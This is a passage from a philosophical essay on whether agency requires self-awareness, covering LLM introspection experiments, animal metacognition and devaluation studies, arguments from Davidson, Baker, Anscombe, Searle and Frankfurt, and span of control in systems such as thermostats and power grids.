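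Ward divides self-awareness into four abilities. The easiest is knowing facts about oneself, as one might learn them from a textbook. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, may have information about its own architecture without knowing that it is the model described. *Self-location* is knowing that such information is about oneself. Ward mentions the philosopher John Perry's story of a shopper who sees a trail of sugar on the floor and then realises that he is the one making the mess. *Introspection* is learning about oneself from internal information. *Self-reflection* is evaluating one's own aims and values and changing them as a result.

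Unlike McCarthy's list, this one leaves out the body. Ward treats embodiment as a separate question and suggests that it may matter mainly because acting in the world helps a creature tell itself apart from its surroundings. He found some evidence of self-location and introspection in current AI systems, but he knew of no tests for self-reflection, the ability that Dennett and Frankfurt considered most important for being a person.

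### Monkeys that decline a test

Animals can't describe their own states, so experimenters have to find behaviour that depends on those states. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), Robert Hampton showed two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from four. A monkey that took the test got a peanut only if it chose correctly. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could decline the test before seeing the four pictures and get a less attractive food pellet instead. On the rest, it had to take the test.

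Both monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. If they had declined at random, they would have done equally well on both kinds of test. They also declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture to remember. This is good evidence that the monkeys monitored their own state, because nothing on the screen when they chose indicated whether they would remember the picture.

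The monkeys' behaviour is weaker evidence that they had beliefs about their memories. A faint memory might make a monkey favour the pellet directly, much as a low battery sends the robot to its charger. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) write that the philosopher Peter Carruthers and others reinterpreted the animal evidence this way, and that progress eventually required neural as well as behavioural evidence. They think research on language models now faces the same problem.

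### Models that describe their own habits

Language models can answer questions about themselves, but their training text is full of people describing their own minds, so a fluent answer is weak evidence of self-awareness. Researchers therefore give a model a new habit and test whether the model can report it.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave models extra training on examples of either risky choices or code with security flaws. They then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. A very small change to one layer was enough for the models to describe their new habit in every answer about risk and in 85 per cent of answers about code. When the habit was playing a game in which the model has to get someone to say a secret word, the models described it in 66 per cent of answers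 for one word and 56 per cent for another.

The mechanism looks simple, since Bozoukov and colleagues could largely reproduce the effect by adding one fixed pattern of numbers, known as a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The vectors for risk and for code were almost unrelated, and removing from one the part that overlapped with the other made little difference. The researchers suggest that the models may be adopting separate "personas" for separate subjects. A general view of oneself should be less divided by subject.

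Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out a further problem with such experiments: training a model to take risks might also train it to call itself risk-seeking, without it inspecting anything inside itself. For a harder task, they invented 100 characters, each of whom had to choose between options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. They assigned each character random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights, and asked it how heavily it was weighing each feature.

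The weights GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights its choices revealed, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The same model without the training scored 0.10, so general knowledge of what people like in a flat does not explain the result. The model never chose and reported in the same conversation, so it couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading its choices. Training the model on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation to 0.74 for the other half.

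Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that this is introspection. As Singh and colleagues note, the model may be drawing on stored knowledge about itself instead of monitoring a decision as it happens. It is also unclear whose preferences these are, because the prompts told GPT-4o to imagine that it was Macbeth buying a flat. An accurate report therefore shows knowledge of how it plays a role, which doesn't obviously involve thinking of itself as "I".

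An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data to predict it. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. But it might get that information by working out what it would answer and then reporting a feature of the answer. A chess player can similarly predict her next move by working out what she would play, without having any beliefs about her beliefs.

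### Models that detect an injected concept

A more direct method is to change a model's internal activity and ask whether it has noticed. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using models made by Anthropic, where he works. He recorded a model's activity when someone asked it about a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

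Lindsey required a model's report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and to come from inside the model, not from the model reading its own output. Ideally, the report should also derive from an internal representation *of* the state, which would be something like a belief about a belief. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the most effective setting. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection, and injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that he had only indirect evidence that their reports derived from an internal representation of the state.

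Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The more successful one, Qwen, reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept in more than 14 per cent. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then often make up what it is. The injection could also clearly produce false reports. In response to a control question at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often than that.

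*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models carry information about which concept was injected. The injection stopped before the question was asked, so the conversation looked the same with or without it. The paper nevertheless explains the result without appealing to beliefs about beliefs. It says that the injected representation persists and that later processing uses it to produce an answer.

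Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they changed only the text, telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. A model that could recognise interference with its internal activity should have distinguished this from an injection. Llama-3.1-70B, which had done well on the original task, often reported the changed text as an injection, and it performed near chance even when "textual manipulation" was one of the permitted answers. Singh and colleagues infer that such reports may express only a general sensitivity to anything odd. They add that even success on their test would not prove that a model represents its own states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain quantity passed a threshold could be just as accurate without being reflective.

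Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on the change in the right way. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model to say which. Three small models averaged between 44 and 66 per cent correct, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, although Zou and colleagues had selected the concepts on which each model did best. One group of components influenced whether the model reported a change, and another influenced which position it gave. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces several stages between the injection and the report. These findings count against the idea that injections merely make models more likely to say yes. They suggest that models can monitor their internal states, but a state can lead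 to a report through several stages without the model having any belief about that state.

A state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model being able to report it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect it where the model formed its answer. Training could teach the model to name the state without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The result does not show that the model felt anything.

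## Arguments that agency requires self-awareness

Searle and Davidson both argue that having beliefs already involves some kind of awareness. For Searle, a state that a language model cannot report would count as a belief or desire only if it could become conscious. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argues that forming an intention requires awareness, and Elizabeth Anscombe argues that carrying one out does.

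### Belief and the concept of belief

Davidson's account of action makes no mention of self-awareness, but his account of belief does. He set it out in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), and it leads to a strict conclusion about agents:

1. Whoever acts intentionally has beliefs.
2. Whoever has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Whoever has the concept of belief can interpret someone else's speech.
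4. Therefore, whoever acts intentionally has the concept of belief and a language.

The requirement of self-awareness comes from premise 2. Davidson thought that believing something requires understanding that one might be wrong, which means grasping the difference between true and false beliefs. His example is a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. The man is surprised, and Davidson held that surprise involves noticing a contrast between what one believed before and what one believes now. The man therefore has a belief about one of his own beliefs.

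Critics of premise 2 reply that a creature can correct a mistake without thinking of it as a mistake. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak. If the cat then mews and the dog runs to the maple, the dog seems to have replaced a false belief with a true one. It may even be startled, which requires what it perceives to conflict with what it expected. But the dog need not also think of itself as having had that expectation.

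Davidson doubted that anyone could say what Malcolm's dog believes, for example whether it thinks that the cat went up the oak or up the oldest tree in sight. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't support premise 2, because the dog's beliefs may just be less specific than our sentences.

Research on young children gives a similar reason for doubt. In a standard test, a child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room, then sees another person move the toy to a basket. When asked where the first person will look for the toy, most children under about four say the basket. They do not seem to grasp that a person can believe something false, yet they surely have beliefs about where the toy is. Some experiments that measure where infants look suggest an earlier grasp of false belief, so Davidson could reply that children acquire the concept of belief in stages, but he would then have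 to accept that they also come to have beliefs in stages.

Premise 3 concerns language, not self-awareness. Davidson thought a creature could get the idea of objective truth only by communicating with others about a shared world, but he admitted he did not know how to show this.

### Intentions and the first person

Baker published "Why Computers Can't Act" in 1981. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, restates her argument so that it covers every possible machine and not only existing ones:

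1. An original agent, whose agency does not merely derive from its designer's, must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
4. Therefore, no machine can be an original agent.

Baker took premise 2 from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought. She added that no name or description can replace "I". For example, Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without absurdity, because he does not know that he is the killer. She also thought that only a being that can refer to itself as "I" can recognise its thoughts as its own. Her premise therefore involves two kinds of self-awareness, thinking of oneself as "I" and being aware of one's own thoughts.

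Berkich replies that premise 2 demands too much even of people. He points out that Davidson's account of action never mentions "I". Baker could answer that Larry still needs a belief about himself to set off for the barber's, but Berkich says this could mean two things. Larry may think "I will get a haircut by going", which does presuppose self-consciousness. Or he may have a belief that is in fact about Larry, which presupposes at most that he can represent himself. Berkich also imagines a caveman, Thog, who meets a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree" and endorse the thought before moving, the delay would very likely kill him.

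However, a belief that is merely about Larry cannot be enough. The hospital robot that did not know it was Unit 7 had a belief about itself and still stayed where it was. Something has to connect an agent's beliefs to its movements, but Baker later recognised that this need not be a thought the agent has about itself. A dog that wants its bone and remembers where it buried it will go there and dig. It reasons from its own position in the world, and Baker thought it could do so without any concept of itself. She called this a *rudimentary* first-person perspective and associated it with minimal, unreflective agency. She thought only persons have a *robust* first-person perspective. The dog's perspective closely resembles the indexical self-awareness that Brinck and Gärdenfors attribute to rats.

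If the rudimentary perspective is enough for forming simple intentions, Baker's case for premise 3 doesn't apply to them, because it concerns the robust perspective. She claimed that no amount of third-person information about oneself forces a shift to first-person knowledge, and that machines have only third-person information. Berkich compares this picture of machines to a wind-up toy car whose route depends entirely on the notches cut in a disk. But machines can also gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, and run evolved programs that no one wrote. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation of the crudest sort, and he grants that a defender still has to show that machines can have beliefs and desires.

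These examples weaken Baker's claim about the robust perspective less, because she objected to the kind of information a machine has, not to its source. A hypothesis in Dietrich's *Computationalism* (1990) would weaken it more. He argues that if all cognition is the computation of functions, then people and computers both have intentionality, and neither makes decisions by an act of will. Baker could then not deny machines a first-person perspective on the ground that they only compute without also denying it to people.

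### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe, a British philosopher, approached action through a question that people ask each other every day. Her argument in *Intention* (1957) runs roughly as follows:

1. An action is intentional only if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason.
2. The question does not apply if the agent was unaware of doing it.
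3. The question also does not apply if the agent knew only by observing that she was doing it.
4. Therefore, someone who acts intentionally knows without observation what she is doing.

A pedestrian crossing the road may notice that she is setting off the traffic lights. Because she had to notice this, she has no reason to give for doing it, although she can say why she is crossing. She knows that she is crossing without having to notice it. Anscombe illustrated this second sort of knowledge with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If both lists say butter but the man has bought margarine, the detective must correct his list, whereas the shopper's mistake is in what he bought.

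This knowledge is a form of self-awareness because the agent knows that *she* is doing something. She does not need beliefs about her beliefs to have it, and she knows her action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he knows that he is turning on the light but not that he is alerting a prowler.

Davidson attacked premise 2 with the example of a man who writes on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to make ten legible copies. He presses hard but doubts that the writing is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, Davidson said, the man is making ten copies intentionally, although he neither knows nor confidently believes it.

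One reply is to weaken the requirement. Perhaps an agent needs to know only some of what she is doing intentionally, and the man does know that he is writing, pressing hard and trying to make copies. Other defenders of Anscombe point out that a man who cared about the tenth copy would normally check it and start again if it was blank. As long as he can do this, they say, he knows that he is making ten copies even if the first attempt fails. If he has only one try, his success looks more like luck. The first reply gives up Anscombe's conclusion as she stated it, while the second keeps it but has to deny that a man who has only one try and is unsure he will succeed can make the copies intentionally.

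Some of her successors require more self-awareness. The blog post *setiya on intentional action* (2009) reports that the philosopher Kieran Setiya holds that an agent does something intentionally only if she has a desire-like belief that she is doing it for a reason. Someone with this belief must have the idea of a reason, which Malcolm's dog presumably lacks.

Anscombe's own condition excludes more or fewer agents depending on what counts as knowledge. While the hospital robot follows a plan to go to the pharmacy, it stores the information that it is going there, and this information does not come from sensing its movements. If storing such information counts as knowledge, simple machines can meet the condition. If the agent must also be able to answer the question "Why?", the condition excludes everything that cannot speak. Anscombe thought that animals have intentions although they cannot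 express them.

### States that could become conscious

Searle defended what he called the connection principle in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). His argument begins with the fact that a person can want water without wanting H₂O, if she knows no chemistry:

1. Every intentional state represents its object under some aspects and not others.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons cannot by themselves settle which aspects these are.
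3. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except facts of that sort.
4. Therefore, an unconscious state has intentionality only if it could become conscious.

Searle used this conclusion against linguists and psychologists who explain speech and vision by unconscious rules that nobody could become aware of. He held that such rules have only as-if intentionality, as a lawn does when we call it thirsty.

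In this argument, Searle requires the possibility of phenomenal consciousness but does not mention any form of self-awareness. He thought it obvious that dogs are conscious, so he had no reason to deny them beliefs and desires. To reach self-awareness, he would need the further premise that a conscious state is one its owner is aware of having. Some theories of consciousness include this premise and others reject it.

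One reply to premise 2 is that behaviour in enough different circumstances does distinguish the two desires. Someone who wants H₂O under that name will reach for a bottle labelled "H₂O", while someone who has never heard of H₂O may not. Searle answered that such evidence always leaves other interpretations open. Dennett would accept this but deny that there is any fact about the desires beyond what the evidence could settle.

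Premise 2 is also in tension with Searle's conclusion. On his view, an unconscious belief consists of neurons that are able to produce a conscious thought. But this ability is itself a fact about neurons. If it settles that the belief is about water and not H₂O, then, contrary to premise 2, a fact about neurons can settle what a belief is about. Searle could reply that we can identify the ability only by mentioning the conscious thought it would produce. But this concerns how we describe the ability, and it leaves open whether the neurons have their content without consciousness.

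It is also unclear when a state "could" be conscious. People with blindsight cannot consciously see part of a scene because of brain damage, yet they can often guess correctly what is there. Searle counted their visual states as accessible to consciousness in principle, because only the damage blocks access. His critics asked why the brain's normal wiring couldn't block access to rules of grammar in the same way. Companies would also be counterexamples if they have beliefs of their own, since a company apparently has no consciousness beyond that of its members.

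### Spiders and primitive agency

Frankfurt's spider example is meant to show that an animal can act without coming close to meeting any of these requirements. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. Only the first spider is moving its own legs.

Frankfurt argued that a creature guides what it does, but not what merely happens in its body. Purpose does not explain this difference. A spider's digestion and the widening of a person's pupils in fading light both serve a purpose, but neither is something the creature does. When a spider walks, it is ready to adjust its legs if something interferes, and the spider itself would make the adjustments. Guidance does not require any actual adjustment. A driver who lets his car coast downhill because he is satisfied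 with its speed is still in control of it, since he could brake at any moment.

Frankfurt's account does not require the spider to think about itself. Its weak point is the idea that the adjustments belong to the spider. A pupil also adjusts to changes, and Frankfurt said little about what makes some adjustments the creature's and others merely those of a mechanism inside it.

Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, tried to say more in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009). For Burge, an organism acts when it behaves as a whole in a coordinated way that serves its functions, and the behaviour comes from its central capacities, not just from one of its parts. A paramecium, a single cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, acts in this sense. A pupil's widening doesn't count as action because only a subsystem produces it. Burge's primitive agents need neither perception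 nor belief.

In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims explains that Burge distinguishes perception from merely registering a stimulus because perception can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge tentatively finds perception in animals as simple as arachnids, so a hunting spider may represent the prey it is moving towards. The philosopher Fred Adams would still not call the spider's behaviour cognitive, because he thinks cognition requires states with conceptual content and classes simpler behaviour as a hardwired response. Sims replies that cognitive science already studies much that doesn't meet Adams's condition. He proposes a continuum of intentionality, in which the complexity of a state depends on how far into the future its content can be directed.

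Frankfurt and Burge give good reasons to think that a creature can act without self-awareness, but neither attributes beliefs and desires to spiders or paramecia. To show that *intentional* action doesn't require self-awareness either, we need an animal whose behaviour depends on what it believes and wants, and a way to tell that it does.

### Rats and the value of food

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argue that an animal's action should be explained by its mental states only if experiments show that the action results from a belief about what it brings about and a desire for that outcome.

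Some behaviour looks purposive but does not count as intentional action. A pigeon that has learnt to associate a visual signal with food will peck at the signal. If experimenters then withhold the food whenever the bird pecks, it gradually stops, and the food returns. This makes the signal attractive again, so the bird resumes pecking and loses its food. A pigeon that wanted food and believed that pecking prevented it would not start pecking again once the food returned.

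Rats can meet the condition, according to *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind without having to do anything. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) says the foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets. The training was short. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) reports that the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at an average of one for every nine presses.

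The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until the rats refused it. This was the food the experimental group had worked for, but the free food for the control group. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were similarly strong.

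No food arrived during the test, so the taste of the spoiled food could not have discouraged the rats directly by punishing each press. Instead, a rat had to combine two things it had learnt on different occasions, that pressing the lever produced this food and that the food was now nasty. A habit would not be enough, because it links the sight of the lever to pressing and contains no information about what follows.

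With more training, pressing can become that kind of habit. In a 1982 study that Nelson describes, Adams let rats earn either 100 or 500 rewards before giving half of each group an aversion to the food. The averse rats pressed less than the others after 100 rewards, but about as much after 500. Those in the 500-reward group did cut back once pressing produced the food again, so they had acquired the aversion. Rats in a more recent experiment, *Stimulus control of habits*, also ignored their aversion until the food reappeared.

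Long training does not always have this effect. Nelson notes that rats stayed sensitive to the food's value in experiments with more than one action and more than one reward. The reward schedule also matters. In a 1983 study, rats that earned food according to how often they pressed were sensitive to its value, while rats whose rewards became available only after a certain time were not, even when the chance of a reward per press was the same. Perez and Dickinson suggest that rats learn what an action achieves by tracking how strongly their rate of pressing correlates with the rate of reward. A rat that does this must keep some record of its own presses, which is self-awareness in the weakest sense, like the hospital robot's awareness of its battery.

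There is independent evidence for two processes. Rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, stayed sensitive to the value of food despite long training. Nelson reports that switching the region off after training restored this sensitivity. The rats seem to have kept their knowledge of what the lever does even while habit controlled their behaviour.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats became ill only once after drinking sugar solution. These rats went on pressing a lever for it unless they had tasted it again before the test. The rats in the 1981 experiments had eaten the food and become ill several times, so they had already tasted it after it became unpleasant. But in other experiments, a single illness was enough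 to reduce responding without another taste. To find out why, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain in a fixed order. A single illness immediately after drinking reduced the action closest to the reward but not the earlier one.

We can describe these events without attributing self-knowledge to the rat, by supposing that it stores a value for the solution and changes that value only when it drinks. We then don't have to say that the rat learns that it dislikes the solution by tasting it again. The belief and the desire in Heyes and Dickinson's condition are about levers and food, and neither has to be about the rat's own states.

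Someone may still doubt that rats have beliefs in the full sense. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that links between actions and outcomes can account for what we ordinarily explain by beliefs and desires. If so, we cannot determine from the experiments whether a rat's knowledge is structured anything like a sentence. Davidson would conclude that the rats have no beliefs, but he would have to rely on premise 2, since nothing in the rats' behaviour requires that conclusion.

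### Having a reason and being aware of it

A rat presses a lever partly because the lever yields food, and in that sense the rat acts for a reason. This does not mean that the rat is aware of this fact *as* a reason. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) argues that philosophers have wrongly conflated two kinds of action: those that happen because they are in fact reasonable ways to get what the agent wants, and those that happen partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable.

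People sometimes act from awareness of their reasons and sometimes without it. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running at once, either to reach the stop in time or to get the driver to see her and wait. She may have only one of these reasons and be aware of neither, because she is thinking only about missing the bus. If she then considers whether the driver can see her, and keeps running because she concludes that he can, she is acting from awareness of her reason.

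Butterfill thinks this explains why two groups of philosophers cannot agree. Suppose Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. She likes lilies, and she also appreciates any gift of flowers. One group says that Ashwin's state of mind determines which of these facts is his reason. The other says that the function of his action determines this, for instance which of the two facts explains why buying people flowers has worked in the past. Butterfill thinks each group has described one kind of purposive action and mistaken it for the only kind.

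Butterfill uses the rat that keeps pressing for a solution it now dislikes to show that purposive action does not require awareness of reasons. An aversion alone should have made it press less, so it must have been pressing in order to get the solution, and it seems unlikely that rats reflect on their reasons. He adds that even if someone explained the rat's behaviour by association alone, the method of testing would still matter, because an animal could pass without being able to think about reasons.

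Butterfill's evidence for the other kind of action is less convincing. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, his passenger, although he knows that bad driving will not impress her. Butterfill argues that we cannot call this irrational unless we judge it by the reasons Tom accepts. That seems right, but what Tom knows about Ayesha does not affect what he does. The example shows that awareness of reasons changes how we should assess an action. A better example of awareness changing the action itself would be a driver who is about to overtake, remembers that bad driving will not impress his passenger, and stays in his lane.

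### Endorsing desires and answering for acts

An agent that never considers its own desires can still be clever and determined. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt called such an agent a *wanton*. He imagined two drug addicts who both crave the drug and want to be free of it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants the second desire to win. When the craving moves him anyway, he can say it does so against his will. The wanton addict does not care which desire wins, though he may plan with great skill how to get the next dose. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children are all wantons, and that some adults may be.

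The unwilling addict also has a second-order volition. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that this is just one more desire, and asked why it should count as the addict's own any more than the craving does. Appealing to a still higher desire raises the same question again. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires, which makes further questions about higher desires pointless. Whether or not this reply works, the difference between the two addicts has practical effects. The unwilling addict has a reason to give his money to a friend for safekeeping, or to enter a clinic on a day when the craving is weak. The wanton may do such things when the desire to refrain happens to be stronger, but he has no settled wish to act on that desire.

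Self-awareness also allows people to answer for what they do. In her 1981 paper, Baker concluded that computers cannot lie, make promises or try to avoid mistakes, because all of these require intentions. Her later view suggests a less sweeping division, in which a dog can try to get its bone, but someone who makes a promise must understand that she herself will have to keep it. Such animals also cannot exchange reasons in the way Dennett described. Experimenters can stop a rat from pressing a lever by spoiling its food, for example, but they cannot persuade it that its reason for pressing was a bad one.

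People can answer for an action they were unaware of at the time. A driver who fails to notice a red light does not, on Anscombe's view, run it intentionally, but others will still expect an explanation or an apology. To give either, the driver has to recognise afterwards that he was the one who drove through it.

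## Span of control and computational complexity

Companies look more intentional than theorem provers, and a simpler explanation than self-awareness is that companies control a great deal while theorem provers control almost nothing. Self-awareness explains the difference poorly because people can talk about what a company wants without settling whether it is aware of itself. More generally, of two systems, the one that controls more of the world looks more intentional, even if it computes less.

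We need experiments on observers to learn whether people find it more natural to ascribe beliefs and goals to such a system, but we can work through cases to check whether doing so predicts more of what the system does.

A small change to McCarthy's thermostat gives the claim some initial support. Suppose an electrician disconnects it from the heater and connects it to a lamp that signals when the people in the house should turn the heater on. If everyone goes away for a winter weekend, the house gets cold, and anyone who predicted its temperature from what the thermostat "wants" will be wrong. The thermostat has lost its control over the heater and most of its apparent intentionality, although it still computes the same comparisons.

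### What counts as span

One could measure a system's span by its *sheer effect*, or how different the world would be without it. One could instead count the *variables it steers*, the quantities it moves towards a target in response to what it detects. The controller of a chemical plant may steer several thousand pressures, temperatures and flows, but only on one site and a few minutes ahead. A third possible measure is the *distance in space and time* of the outcomes the system pursues. A forester who plants oaks for felling in 150 years steers very few variables, but the outcome she pursues is much further away in time.

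These measures can give different results for the same system. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, points out that humans took over the world without anyone having to plan for it over centuries. Many people each extended their own influence a little, for instance by improving a tool. The combined effect was enormous, but most of the outcomes they pursued were local.

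A system can have large effects without steering toward them, so the size of its effects doesn't measure its ability to steer. A hurricane can flatten a coastal town, but if a weather front pushes it out to sea, nothing in the hurricane brings it back. If it wanted to reach the town, we would expect it to turn around. The philosopher Mariam Thalos argues that control involves more than causation. Her example of a causal law is that water promotes plant growth. Rain can cause a plant to grow, but a gardener who waters it less after rain both causes and controls its growth.

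### The cost of a computation and the difficulty of a problem

"Computes less" is ambiguous too. Someone who sorts a million names by inserting each one into its place in a growing list needs about 250 billion comparisons. A better method, which sorts small groups and then merges them, needs about 20 million. Making many comparisons may therefore only mean that the method is bad, and a wasteful program can compute a great deal while having very little problem-solving ability. For this reason, computer scientists define a problem's difficulty by the best possible method, and ask how the computation it needs grows as the problem gets larger.

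The amount of computation also depends on how we describe the system. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* argues that observing a mechanism more or less finely can change both the number of states it appears to have and the complexity class of its behaviour. A thermostat has two states if we note only whether the heater is on, and a vast number if we record every voltage. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, makes a related point about simple models, which many people expect to generalise better to new cases. Simplicity is a property of a model's form and generalisation is a property of its function, and he argues that any correlation between them depends on interpretation when a system interacts with its surroundings. We therefore have to decide what counts as a step before we can say that one system computes less than another.

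### Four systems compared

In the table, each comparison or arithmetic operation counts as one step. The figures are rough estimates based on a thermostat taking one reading a minute and making two comparisons per reading, 1,000 generators each taking ten readings a second and doing two operations per reading, and the theorem prover performing a billion operations a second.

| System | Sheer effect | Variables steered | Distance of the outcome | Operations per day | Difficulty of the problem |
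|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thermostat | One warm house | One | One house, minutes ahead | 3,000 | Trivial |
| 1,000 independent thermostats | 1,000 warm houses | 1,000 | One house each, minutes ahead | 3 million | Trivial |
| A power-grid regulator with one simple rule | A steady supply for a continent | One | A continent, seconds ahead | 2 billion | Easy |
| A theorem prover that runs for days and prints one line | One line of text | None | None outside the computer | 86 trillion | Sometimes very high |

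The grid regulator responds to changes in frequency. Generators on the same alternating-current grid turn in step, so they share one frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe. When a power station fails, the others have to carry its load, so they slow down slightly and the frequency falls. Each generator then follows the same rule and raises its output in proportion to the fall. On a typical setting, a 5 per cent drop in frequency would call for a generator's full output, so a drop of 0.1 hertz, or 0.2 per cent, raises its output by 4 per cent of the maximum. A slower controller later brings the frequency back to 50 hertz.

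Comparing the power grid with the theorem prover supports the claim. If we say that the grid "wants" to stay at 50 hertz, we can predict that generators in Poland will produce more power when a station fails in Spain, and we can make similar predictions about any other station on the grid. The theorem prover performs about 50,000 times as many operations in a day as the grid, but saying that it "wants" a proof tells us little about anything outside the computer. In 1996 the program EQP ran for about eight days before it proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. During that time, an observer could have predicted only that it would keep searching and might eventually print a proof.

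The 1,000 thermostats share no goal, even though they steer 1,000 variables and the grid regulator steers only one. By that measure, they should look far more intentional than the regulator. If together they wanted the town to be warm, we would expect the thermostats in other houses to respond when one house lost its roof, but they carry on as before. Each supports the same modest predictions as a single thermostat, and grouping them adds none.

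A small addition could change this. Suppose an electricity company connects the thermostats to a computer that adds up the power their heaters use and adjusts the settings to keep the total below a limit. If one family refuses to let its house get cooler, the computer turns the others down a little further. It now makes sense to say that the system is trying to stay below the limit, although the computer needs to do little more than add 1,000 numbers.

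*Self-organization and Self-governance* describes a similar centre on a ship. The crew take sightings, plot the ship's position on a map, compare it with the destination and issue commands for the sails and rudder. The map combines everything the crew find out. The generators have no such map, but their shared frequency serves part of the same purpose, because any failure changes it for all of them. A system's parts can therefore act together without a centre, provided that what happens to one part affects what the others do.

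### A machine that looks up its replies

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation with almost no processing. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could be typed in, say, an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on.

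Nobody could build such a list. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, which implies around 10³⁰¹ sensible texts of 1,000 letters, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block only needed the list to be possible in principle. He wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and he thought that the only intelligence this system showed was its programmers'.

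The judge, however, would find it as useful to ascribe beliefs and goals to this machine as to a person typing the same replies. Block's example supports the span-of-control claim because it shows that a system can appear intentional without doing much computation while it runs. One could reasonably count the programmers' work in preparing the list as well, in which case the machine is no longer an example of low computation.

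The machine is also a problem for the claim, because it controls only the text on a screen. A hospital's heating system controls more of the physical world, yet the judge would ascribe far more beliefs and goals to the machine. The chess program raises the same problem, since its moves affect only a board.

### Correcting disturbances towards one outcome

We can repair the claim by instead measuring how many different disturbances a system corrects for in reaching one outcome. To do this, we choose an outcome, list the things that would prevent it if the system did not respond, and count how many of them the system's responses overcome.

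A chess program now scores very well. After each side has made two moves, the game can have gone in 197,281 ways, and a good program can continue sensibly from each toward the same goal of winning. Block's machine also scores well because it has a suitable reply to whatever the judge types. A hurricane may replace the ring of storms around its eye, so its score is perhaps not zero, but it corrects very little. The theorem prover receives one problem and returns one answer, and it doesn't have to respond to anything in between.

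A critic could point out that the 1,000 thermostats correct a great many disturbances towards the outcome "all 1,000 houses are warm". But they never make up for one another's failures. This suggests a further condition, that when one part of the system fails, the others should change what they do in a way that protects the outcome. Generators on a grid meet this condition.

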